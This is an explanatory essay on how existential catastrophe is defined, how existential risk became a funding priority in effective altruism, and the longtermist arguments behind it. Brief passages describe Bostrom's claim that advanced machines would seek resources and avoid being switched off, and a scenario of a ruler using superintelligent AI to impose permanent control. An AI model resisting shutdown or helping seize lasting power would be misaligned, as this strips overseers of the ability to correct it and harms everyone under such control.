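| Definition | Is the takeover an existential catastrophe? | Is losing the last chance one? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | No |
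| Fall in the value of the best possible future | No | Yes |
| Ord's loss of potential | Yes | Unclear, because very little was left |
| Loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of most of the value that would actually have existed | 99% likely | 1% likely |

Ord counts the takeover because he explicitly includes cases with "some remote chance of recovery". The answer in the last row depends on whether the regime would have fallen without the perfected surveillance. If it would have, humanity ultimately lost little through the takeover and lost nearly everything when the surveillance was perfected.

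I would not rely much on the label alone here, because it hides a large difference between the two events.

The takeover removes about 990,000 units and losing the last chance removes about 10,000, although each is 99% of what there was to lose. A government with a limited budget should therefore spend up to a hundred times as much on preventing the takeover as on preserving the last chance. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a similar but broader complaint that the field's vocabulary has entrenched some rules of thumb and draws people away from calculating expected value.

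The baseline also matters. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1,000 units, but most futures go badly, so the expected value is only 40. Humanity then settles permanently into a future worth 50. Bostrom could call this a flawed realisation because it achieves only 5% of what was possible, even though it is better than the expected value.

### Can bad news be a catastrophe?

An expected value depends on probabilities, so the definition has to specify which probabilities to use. Greaves notes that if they are just someone's opinions, a bad day or a tingle in the little finger could count as an existential catastrophe by making that person pessimistic enough about the future. She prefers evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome.

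New evidence can still cause problems for the definition. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship has used advanced AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Suppose their evidence supports an 80% chance of success, and the future is worth 100 units if they succeed and nothing if they fail, so its expected value is 80. Then somebody leaks documents that make it 99% certain that the regime can never fall, and the expected value drops to 1.

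The leak only revealed a loss that had already happened, though it seems to have destroyed almost everything. Greaves avoids counting it as a catastrophe by asking what the leak would cause, instead of what people would learn from it. Leaking documents doesn't make a regime any more permanent, so on this approach the expected value stays at 80. She admits that the distinction makes little difference in practice, because nobody could prevent the bad news without also giving up the chance of good news.

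Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities, which don't depend on anyone's evidence. On this reading, the takeover is the catastrophe, and the leak does not change the expected value. But if the laws of physics fix everything in advance, the actual future always has a probability of 100%, and no event can lower the expected value. Greaves considers using the probabilities of everyday life instead, in the sense that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. President Kennedy used probability in this sense when he put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". However, it is hard to decide which level of description to use, since psychology and chemistry might give different probabilities.

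Evidential probabilities create a different problem when a catastrophe is already known. If a permanent tyranny began in 2010 and everyone knew about it by 2023, the evidence in 2023 would already include the tyranny, so supposing that it happened would not lower the expected value of the future. Greaves suggests judging the event by the evidence available before it occurred.

### Does slow decline count?

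If humanity's prospects got 1% worse every year, no single year's loss would be large, but after a century 63% of the expected value would be gone. Greaves says that a "large fraction" might reasonably mean 50% or 90%. At 50%, the century as a whole would be an existential catastrophe, while at 90% the decline would have to continue for about 230 years to count as one.

A definition based on events covers a century of decline only if the whole decline counts as one event. One of the definitions Greaves considers avoids this question by comparing expected value at two dates, however far apart. Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a decisive event. If people wasted the future through many small failures, he would call the result terrible but not an existential catastrophe. Some critics have responded with definitions based on vulnerability or gradually accumulating harm.

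Under Ord's definition, a slow process can count as an existential catastrophe if it has a point of no return. In a passage on climate change that Convergence Analysis quotes, he dates the catastrophe to the moment humanity's potential is lost, even if the worst effects come much later. People might not notice that moment when it happens.

### A description or a judgement?

Bostrom says that his first two classes are purely descriptive. In principle, someone could establish that humanity had died out or stopped developing without deciding whether this was bad. But identifying a flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a view about what makes a future good. He compares "existential risk" to "democracy", a term that certainly doesn't apply to a jar of pebbles but requires a value judgement in harder cases.

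He also extends the term to cover moral uncertainty. If a reliable genie offered humanity any future it chose, and everyone agreed on one, there would be no doubt about what would happen. There would still be an existential risk, because the chosen future might be much worse than people think.

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have seen some advantages in a purely descriptive definition. For example, it might be easier to use in scientific settings that discourage explicit value judgements. She isn't convinced, and nobody has produced a descriptive definition except ones that cover only extinction. A descriptive definition would also only shift the disagreement between people with different values, from whether an existential catastrophe had happened to whether it was bad.

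The same issue affects what the concept covers. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes surviving from making good futures better, and describes the usual approach as avoiding futures of roughly zero value. Improving a rich but mediocre future is already part of reducing existential risk if such a future counts as a flawed realisation. If only near-worthless futures count, it is a separate project that competes for the same money.

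### Futures worse than extinction

Some people worry most about risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks), meaning suffering on a vastly greater scale than any so far. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats these as a category that overlaps with existential catastrophe. A permanent tyranny that tortured most of its subjects would belong to both.

Other cases fit only one category. A civilisation spread across many galaxies could be wonderful for nearly everyone and still contain more misery than there has ever been on Earth. Humanity would have achieved most of its potential, so on most views this would not be an existential catastrophe, but someone who prioritises reducing suffering might think it worse than extinction.

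Greaves describes a case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and have no descendants. By 2200 life is back to normal. The loss of value could be as great as in extinction, so a simple expected value definition would include this case. Greaves thinks it may be better to leave such cases out, since the realistic dangers would reduce value throughout the future. Her preferred definition therefore requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", measured against immediate, painless extinction.

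That baseline is also a problem for people who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. If the future is worth less than nothing, extinction is a gain, and talk of losing a fraction of the future's value makes little sense. Greaves accepts that anyone who doesn't think extinction is very bad will need a different benchmark. Bostrom's definition still counts extinction as an existential catastrophe, because it doesn't require the outcome to be bad.

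Bostrom noticed in 2013 that some conditions might be much worse than death. In a footnote he suggested that his grid could have another column, for "hellish severity", but he didn't explore it. Without that column, extinction and endless torment fall in the same box, and maxipok treats them alike. Suppose that a good future is worth 100 units, extinction is worth zero and a future of astronomical suffering is worth −1,000. One policy carries a 10% risk of extinction, and another carries a 9% risk of astronomical suffering. Their expected values are:

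0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 = 90

0.91 × 100 − 0.09 × 1,000 = 1

Maxipok favours the policy that risks astronomical suffering, because it offers a 91% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe instead of 90%.

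## How did existential risk become a priority of effective altruism?

Ord co-founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. It asked its members to pledge a tenth of their income, and at first they gave mainly to fight poverty. Ord also did research with the Future of Humanity Institute, where colleagues worried about asteroids, engineered viruses and superintelligent machines. The movement that grew out of the pledge later spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on such risks.

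### Oxford, the blogs and the charity evaluators

Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology writer who thought this would be a "make or break century". In its early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), dates the move away from enhancement to about 2010. It also quotes an online commenter who blamed the institute's scattered output on a lack of unrestricted money, which meant its researchers had to chase academic grants and then do the less relevant work the grants paid for.

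In the United States, Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on artificial intelligence. The Oxford institute started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006, and Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became its main writers. Yudkowsky's posts became the basis of a new forum, LessWrong, in 2009. Most of these posts were about reasoning with probabilities and avoiding common mistakes, but readers who came for that would eventually come across his views on AI there too.

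The people who wanted to improve charity had different concerns. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left a hedge fund in 2007 to found GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they save or improve lives cheaply. Ord wrote an influential paper on health programmes in poor countries. According to Sandberg, Ord found that their cost-effectiveness differed by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who chose carelessly could easily lose 99% of the good they might have done.

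The two groups therefore shared a method before they had a common cause. If one health programme can be a hundred times better than another, the same might be true of whole causes, and Bostrom already considered reducing existential risk a candidate for such a cause.

### Third on a list of four

In 2013 most of these organisations sent people to an Effective Altruism Summit. A week later Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's new name), published *Four focus areas of effective altruism*. He ordered the areas roughly by how large and visible they seemed:

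1. poverty reduction
2. "meta" work, such as recruiting people and advising them on careers
3. the far future, including existential risk
4. animal suffering

For the far future, he cited Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* and Beckstead's thesis. He headed an AI organisation, so he had an interest in presenting the far future as an established part of the movement. But he put it below poverty and mentioned an important disagreement. Karnofsky and the researcher Paul Christiano had argued that even if nearly all value lies in the far future, working on nearer goals such as reducing poverty might be the best way to realise it.

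Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, had been blunter the year before. On LessWrong, he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation working on AI risk, and advised against donating to it. So he knew the case for AI risk well by then.

An early *EA Handbook* introduced newcomers to existential risk alongside global poverty and animal welfare. Its section on choosing a cause included "Preventing Human Extinction", by Beckstead, Singer and Wage, along with GiveWell's "Your Dollar Goes Further Overseas" and Singer's chapter on speciesism.

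### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists needed a way to compare causes as different as malaria and asteroids. Their usual test, in a version that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours popularised, multiplies three quantities:

- importance: the good done by solving a given share of the problem
- tractability: the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve
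- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar represents

The shares and percentages cancel, leaving the good done by an extra dollar. Suppose that two diseases each kill a million people a year, and that doubling the spending on either would prevent 10% of the deaths. The world spends $1 billion a year on one and $10 million on the other. If a donor has $1 million, and small increases have proportional effects, the results are:

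| | Well-funded disease | Neglected disease |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in spending | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of deaths prevented | 0.01% | 1% |
| Lives saved | 100 | 10,000 |

The same money does a hundred times as much good where spending is a hundred times lower.

Existential risk scores very high on importance. On the total view, with Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, that score can outweigh almost any weakness on the other two criteria. It is high even for someone who counts only the eight billion people alive now. The field was also clearly neglected. According to Sandberg, the Future of Humanity Institute, then the best-known centre in the field, received about £4.4 million from its main funding sources between 2005 and 2016, or roughly £400,000 a year.

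The case is weakest on tractability. GiveWell can count children who survive, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a research grant prevented. A cause may also be neglected because there is little anyone can do about it. Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder, acknowledges in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that almost no funding in an area can be a sign of "great promise but also great uncertainty".

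The score also changes as funding grows. An extra $1 million increases a field's funding by 0.6% when the field receives $168 million a year, but by only 0.1% when it receives $1 billion. If nothing else changes, the extra million does about a sixth as much good at the higher level of funding. People who still favour the cause after such growth need to believe that the problem has become more important or easier to work on.

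### A bestseller, new centres and a large donor

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). An early manuscript circulated at a conference in Oxford in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke.

Like Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, the book warns that a highly capable machine need not share human values. It also argues that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help achieve nearly any goal. If that is right, a machine could be dangerous even if its programmers meant no harm.

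*Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller and made existential risk easier to act on. Bostrom's 2002 paper had listed eleven ways humanity could go extinct, and for many of them an ordinary donor could see nothing to fund. After 2014, artificial intelligence was the leading danger, and it raised research questions that a computer scientist could be hired to answer.

The number of organisations working on existential risk also grew. The philosopher Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped to create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012. Its first executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Tallinn and Max Tegmark were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts in 2014. Elon Musk gave it $10 million for AI safety research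 the following January, and $1.8 million from its first round of grants went to researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Global Priorities Institute gives 2018 as its founding date. Haggstrom (2024) lists all three new organisations among those that the Future of Humanity Institute helped to inspire.

The largest funder came from the part of the movement focused on poverty. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna had set up a foundation called Good Ventures, which Muehlhauser's 2013 list placed under poverty reduction because it worked closely with GiveWell. That partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led and which began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had changed his mind about the danger from AI.

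Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times the £4.4 million that the institute's main sources had provided up to 2016, and was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. The institute grew to about 40 staff and set up teams on biological risk and AI governance, as well as a two-year programme for young researchers.

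People as well as money moved between these organisations. Beckstead and Andrew Snyder-Beattie both went from the institute to Open Philanthropy, where Snyder-Beattie now runs biosecurity grantmaking. Muehlhauser also became a grantmaker there. By the late 2010s, some of the people deciding which existential risk projects to fund had worked on such projects themselves a few years earlier.

### FTX and the closures in Oxford

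Effective altruists had long encouraged some graduates to take highly paid jobs and give most of the money away. The *EA Handbook* includes MacAskill's essay advising people to "Go Work on Wall Street". MacAskill gave similar advice in person to a physics student called Sam Bankman-Fried, who went into finance and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

In February 2022 Bankman-Fried and colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, headed by Beckstead, to improve humanity's long-term prospects. They hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and had committed roughly $160 million by September. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, leaving many grantees without money they had been counting on. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

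FTX's collapse removed a major donor, but Open Philanthropy, which was giving about $650 million a year across all its causes, continued to make grants. In a discussion of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a reader calculated from the published figures that grants for long-term causes fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 9% for global health. Grants for animal welfare fell by 23%, though few of FTX's grants had been for that cause.

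The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, but not for lack of money, as much of the £13.3 million was still unspent. According to the institute's own statement, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation" by rules. His colleagues invented a unit called "the Oxford" for the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into their account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

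That is one side's account. In a statement carried by the Oxford Times, the university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* also attributes the closure to the faculty's decisions, but the evidence it quotes is the institute's own statement and Sandberg's report.

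The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025 without giving a reason on its website. Open Philanthropy's grants to the institute included two, totaling about $3.1 million, that the funder classed as work on global catastrophic risks. In some of the institute's best-known papers, Thorstad attacked the arithmetic of existential risk, which counts against the idea that such funders fund only work they agree with.

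Oxford University thus lost both institutes within sixteen months. The Future of Humanity Institute's AI governance team, once its largest, had already left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, becoming an independent organisation.

### How far did priorities move?

Global health received most effective altruism funding for a long time. *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public records, counted $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, of which about 63% went to global health.

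The latest estimate comes from Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. He puts the total for 2025 at about $2 billion, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. The share going to global catastrophic risks rose from about 20% to 30%, while global health received about half. Open Philanthropy appears in his figures as Coefficient Giving, the name it adopted in November 2025:

| Source of money in 2025 | Total | Global health | Global catastrophic risks | Animal welfare |
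|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 35% | 50% | 10% |
| GiveWell | $490 million | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone else | $490 million | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Coefficient Giving therefore supplied about $500 million of the $600 million that went to catastrophic risks. Among the funders in the bottom row, the share for those risks fell from 30% to 20%, but their total giving grew, so the amount they gave to those risks stayed at about $100 million. Nearly all the increase in funding for catastrophic risks came from Coefficient Giving.

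These figures are rough. Moore used an AI model to help sort the money by cause, his spreadsheet isn't public, and several funders of AI safety didn't send him their totals. Earlier estimates have needed correction. The 2025 update first reported that funding had been falling since 2022, but the claim was withdrawn when readers supplied missing grants.

The movement's surveys measure opinion instead of money. In 2015, the first year they covered causes, global health was clearly first. In *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 1,687 people named at least one top priority. Global poverty still led, followed by climate change, with the risk from AI a close third.

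By 2024, AI risks had become about as high a priority as global health. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which had about 1,850 responses, 35% of respondents called AI risks a top priority and 30% called global health and poverty one. About 70% rated each as a top or near-top priority. When asked how to divide the movement's resources, respondents on average allocated 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to animals.

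Existential risk became one of two or three leading priorities but never displaced global health. Its share of the money in 2025 was close to what the survey's respondents wanted, while animals received about 10%, much less than they wanted. The respondents may not be typical, though. Moore estimates that around 86,000 donors gave through these organisations in 2025, and people who fill in a long survey about effective altruism are probably more committed than most of them.

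### Why did they move?

The simplest explanation is that people heard the arguments and found them convincing. Ord and Karnofsky, for example, both began with global poverty and knew the evidence for cheap ways to save lives, but came to put great weight on existential risk. Pedersen and Moss found that people who think the long-term future is the most important consideration tend to give AI risks a higher priority.

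However, persuasion is a poor explanation of the timing. Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste* in 2003, and global health was still well ahead twelve years later. The average respondent in 2024 was neutral about longtermism, with many people at each end of the scale. Average agreement with longtermism had fallen slightly since 2022, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, while the priority given to AI risks had risen, so something other than persuasion must have caused at least the recent rise.

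Large donors are one possible explanation. Without one of them, Coefficient Giving, only about a tenth of the money in 2025 would have gone to catastrophic risks and about 70% to global health, according to Moore's figures. Money also paid for careers, so a graduate choosing between causes in 2018 could apply for a salaried research post on existential risk that hadn't existed five years earlier.

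But opinion among committed members shifted before funding did. In an earlier *EA Survey*, from a period when global health still received most of the funding, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, compared with 13% who gave it only to a near-term one. Later grants can hardly explain that preference. Moskovitz and Tuna, who had started out with GiveWell, were also acting on advice from people whom the arguments had persuaded, so the influence of donors partly depends on persuasion.

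In the same survey, less engaged respondents leaned slightly the other way, by 31% to 26%. The gap between more and less engaged members was still there in 2024, when highly engaged people wanted to give 39% of resources to longtermist causes and the rest wanted to give 30%. Perhaps people who become deeply involved hear more of the arguments and change their minds. Or perhaps people who care about malaria find that the movement's events and jobs are mostly about AI, and become less involved. Either would produce the same gap, and researchers would have to follow the same individuals for years to tell which is responsible. The report on the 2019 survey noted the lack of such data.

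Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is direct evidence that funders set out to recruit people. In it, Alexander Berger recalls that his organisation's early AI grants went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres. One grant, of $250,000 in 2019, funded a student project connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project became a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Such recruitment would enlarge the AI safety profession even if nobody already in the movement changed their mind.

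Progress in AI best explains what has happened since 2020. In the surveys, AI risks have risen steadily in priority since 2015, while nuclear war and the other extinction risks have fallen since 2020, along with climate change and mental health. If longtermist arguments or donors had been raising the priority of existential risk as a whole, those other extinction risks should have risen too. Since 2022, the only cause besides AI risks to gain priority has been animal welfare, which has nothing to do with extinction.

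Berger's account fits this. He spent most of his career there on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He kept half expecting AI progress to slow, but it didn't. He also says that more capable models have made safety research easier to test. That increase in tractability could justify spending more on the field even though it is no longer so neglected.

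Rapid progress can't explain why anyone started working on AI safety, though. Open Philanthropy funded it seven years before ChatGPT, when, Berger says, such grants felt highly speculative. By the time the technology made the danger seem urgent to outsiders, effective altruists already had researchers, organisations and a donor in place, because some people had taken the older arguments seriously.

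### AI risk without longtermism

Someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years can justify working on its risks without appealing to future generations. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the next decade, the expected death toll among the eight billion people alive today is 80 million.

This is increasingly how the largest funder explains itself. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals for its work on AI safety, security and recruitment, and for biosecurity:

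| Year | AI | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of the previous year. Its stated reasons are that transformative AI may arrive soon, that the world isn't ready, and that a wave of new donors may be coming. The announcement doesn't cite the number of people who might live in the far future.

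Funding for global health has also grown, so the larger AI budget has not so far reduced spending on causes such as malaria. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

What organisations write may have changed more than what their supporters believe. A reader of the 2024 survey asked why anyone still treated AI risk as a longtermist cause when so many people expect it to matter within ten years. The survey team replied that people who rated AI safety highly wanted to give almost twice as much to longtermist causes as others did. The survey's label for those causes included "global catastrophic risks", so some respondents probably chose it with the next decade in mind. But people who rated AI safety highly were also more likely to agree with a separate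 statement about the very long-term future that did not mention AI.

An argument from short timelines is easier to accept than one from 10¹⁶ future lives, but it depends more on forecasts. If AI progress stalled, the urgency would fade, though Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing anyway. The argument also does much less for work on other existential risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biosecurity in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). In the discussion of the 2025 funding update, one reader pointed out that the Cambridge centre had shrunk and that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had been forced to make deep cuts.

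## Why does longtermism put existential risk first?

When Muehlhauser listed the far future among effective altruism's causes in 2013, he cited Beckstead's doctoral thesis alongside Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom had argued mainly from the number of people who could live in space. Beckstead tried to show that people with many different moral views should care most about the distant future, but he didn't think this implied Bostrom's maxipok rule. Someone who cares about the distant future could work to prevent extinction or try to improve schools, constitutions or moral beliefs instead. Longtermists still disagree about how to divide their efforts.

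### Beckstead's argument

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that what matters most for the world as a whole is "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions, billions and trillions of years. He has four premises:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
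3. Some of the things humanity could do would shape the future to a degree that isn't ridiculously small. Making it one millionth better, in expectation, would be enough.
4. If the future is worth that much and people can shape it to that degree, then shaping it well matters most.

For the first premise, Beckstead gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least:

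0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

To get from length to value, he divides history into long periods, such as centuries, and makes four assumptions about them:

| Assumption | What it means | Who would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Additionality | A century of good lives is better than an empty one | Someone with a strict person-affecting view |
| Period Independence | By and large, what a century adds doesn't depend on how other centuries go | Someone who thinks that after enough good centuries, more of them add less |
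| Temporal Impartiality | A century's value doesn't depend on when it happens | Someone who thinks later wellbeing counts for less just because it is later |
| Risk Neutrality | A gamble is worth its expected value | Someone who ignores very small probabilities |

Beckstead doesn't say exactly what makes a century go well, so people who care about knowledge or justice as well as happiness can accept all four. He then argues that a dramatic success that made this century go twice as well would be worth one extra century. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth a millionth of 10 billion years, or 10,000 years, a hundred times as much. He thinks humanity has probably managed cuts of that size already, by tracking asteroids, watching for new diseases and scaling back nuclear arsenals.

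He doesn't claim to be very confident in his thesis, only that most thoughtful people should take it more seriously than they do. He also leaves open how much one generation has a duty to sacrifice for later ones, and whether the future will be good on balance, though he tends to think it will be. If it won't be, the same arithmetic implies that prolonging it would be a terrible mistake.

### Extinction is only one way to change course

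If you cure a child's blindness, the child's better life is what Beckstead calls a proximate benefit. The child may also grow up to be a more productive worker, and the parents will have more time for other things, so the economy may grow very slightly faster. That speeds up development without changing the path the world is on, as a trajectory change would.

Thomas Edison's light bulb mostly sped up progress, since somebody else would soon have invented one. The US Constitution is a better candidate for a trajectory change, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and the actual one is hard to amend. Extinction would be the most extreme trajectory change.

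Beckstead also distinguishes targeted efforts, which aim at a specific effect on the far future, from broad ones, which rely on benefits that nobody can foresee in detail. Either kind of effort can address either kind of change:

| | Targeted | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk | Deflecting an asteroid | Making war less likely through better institutions |
| Other trajectory changes | Influencing the wording of a new constitution | Giving children a better moral education |

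This is why he rejects maxipok. A lasting improvement in values might make the whole future 0.1% better without preventing any catastrophe. If the future is worth 10 billion years, that improvement is worth 10 million, as much as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Preventing a catastrophe would achieve far more, but a small change in values may be much easier. He therefore recommends creating good trajectory changes and avoiding bad ones, including existential catastrophes.

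Much of the thesis is nevertheless about existential risk, for practical reasons. People can reduce it without knowing much about the far future, and neither markets nor governments have much incentive to deal with it. It is also easier to explain than other trajectory changes.

Judging good deeds by their long-run effects leads to some uncomfortable conclusions. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries produce more innovation. He also came to see the suffering of animals on factory farms as relatively less important. Both judgements depend on knowing roughly how far the effects of ordinary actions spread and whether they are good, which he himself says nobody knows. Faster innovation could also bring dangerous technologies sooner.

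### Who named it?

The view got its name four years after Beckstead's thesis. Finding a good name had become more urgent because Ord was writing *The Precipice*, and he and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith began discussing options with colleagues. MacAskill proposed "longtermism" in October 2017. The Conversation's *Longtermism* credits him alone, while some other accounts also credit Ord. MacAskill recalls that Ord and Carlsmith took part in the search but says he came up with the word himself.

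MacAskill later noticed a technical problem with his first definition, under which the value of an action depends mostly on its very long-run effects. Suppose two projects each do 1,000 units of good in the far future, but one does 10 units today and the other does 20. Nearly all of each project's value lies in the far future, but the choice between them depends entirely on how much good they do today. A useful definition therefore has to compare the options people have.

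### Asteroids, pandemics and AI against bednets

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, make that comparison. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins about 100 years from now. The decisions they have in mind are how a society or a donor should spend money and how a person should choose a career. (The paper is also a chapter of the 2025 Oxford collection on longtermism. The figures here come from the 2021 version.)

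Their benchmark for near-term good is the distribution of bednets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They compare this with finding the remaining large asteroids that might hit the Earth. The chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across will hit in the next century is about one in 150 million. They assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that with advance warning people could cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding the asteroids therefore reduces the risk of extinction by:

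1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 1 in 300 billion

The search would cost at most $1.2 billion, which is 12 million lots of $100. Each $100 therefore reduces the risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹. If 10²⁴ people can be expected to live in the future, that saves:

2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 10²⁴ lives ≈ 300,000 lives

They repeat the exercise for pandemics and for AI, with two much smaller estimates of the future population. The smallest allows only for people on Earth, with ten billion living in each century for a million years. For each $100, the number of lives saved is:

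| Use of the money | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, only AI work does more good than bednets, and the figures for AI have the weakest evidence. Astronomers can count asteroids, but Greaves and MacAskill had to judge that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They call the first figure highly conservative, and it is well below most of the expert estimates they cite. The second is harder to check, because nobody has seen such a catastrophe prevented. Even so, on the smallest estimate, the AI work would match bednets if it were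 4,000 times less effective than they suppose.

Two developments reduce that margin somewhat. The first is growth in funding. When the paper appeared, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is on track to spend over $1 billion in 2026. If an extra dollar now achieves only a thirtieth as much, the 100 lives in the table fall to about three, still far more than bednets would save.

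Thorstad's objection weakens the argument more. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, surviving this one is worth only five centuries of human life. At ten billion lives a century, each $100 spent on AI safety would save about 0.05 lives, only twice as many as $100 spent on bednets, and a fifth of that benefit would fall in the present century. AI safety would still be a good use of money, but its benefits to the far future would no longer be much larger than the benefits of the best things people could do for the present.

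Greaves and MacAskill also say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects, so the argument may cover less than its name suggests. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal form, which the standard arguments support, from an expansive one, in which long-term priorities would stay just as compelling even after large investments in them. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

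### Why most effects fade

The obvious objection to longtermism is that the effects of most actions seem to fade. A bridge built in 1700 helped travellers for a while, but by now it has probably fallen down, or someone else would have built one there anyway. If everything people do is like this, the near future matters most. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis and accept that it is true of many decisions.

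They look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that tend to last for an extremely long time once the world is in them. An action can have lasting effects if:

- there are at least two such states, and one is much better than the other
- the world isn't in either yet but could soon settle into one of them
- people can change the probability of each.

Extinction meets these conditions better than almost anything else. Humanity is extremely unlikely to evolve again, so its extinction would still matter in a million years. This conclusion doesn't depend on predicting what people would be doing then. The work of preventing extinction also takes place on a familiar timescale. A government that strengthens its defences against pandemics is trying to stop something that might happen in the next few decades, and it can test vaccines and count the laboratories that handle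 dangerous viruses. Preventing extinction is therefore a fairly predictable way to change the distant future, whereas a donor would not know how to improve the music or tax laws of the year 10,000.

Extinction is certainly permanent, but survival has to be persistent too, which is the assumption that Thorstad questions.

The argument also covers outcomes other than extinction. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian ruler who is the first to develop superintelligent AI and uses it to conquer the world. An AI army and police force make rebellion impossible, and the ruler passes power to a machine with the same goals, which can copy itself and never dies. Such a regime might last as long as civilisation does. It might also settle other star systems and have an enormous population, so people who count only the risk of extinction would overlook it.

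### Tarsney's model

In Tarsney's model, the result depends on how quickly an intervention's effects fade. The intervention raises the probability that the world will be in a good state, such as one where civilisation survives. Each year afterwards, there is some chance *r* that an outside event will cancel the difference it made. For example, a later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or, if the intervention was a political reform, another generation might have carried out the same reform.

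In the simplest case, each year in the good state is equally valuable. The effect then lasts for 1 ÷ *r* years on average:

| Chance of cancellation each year | Average duration of the effect |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years |
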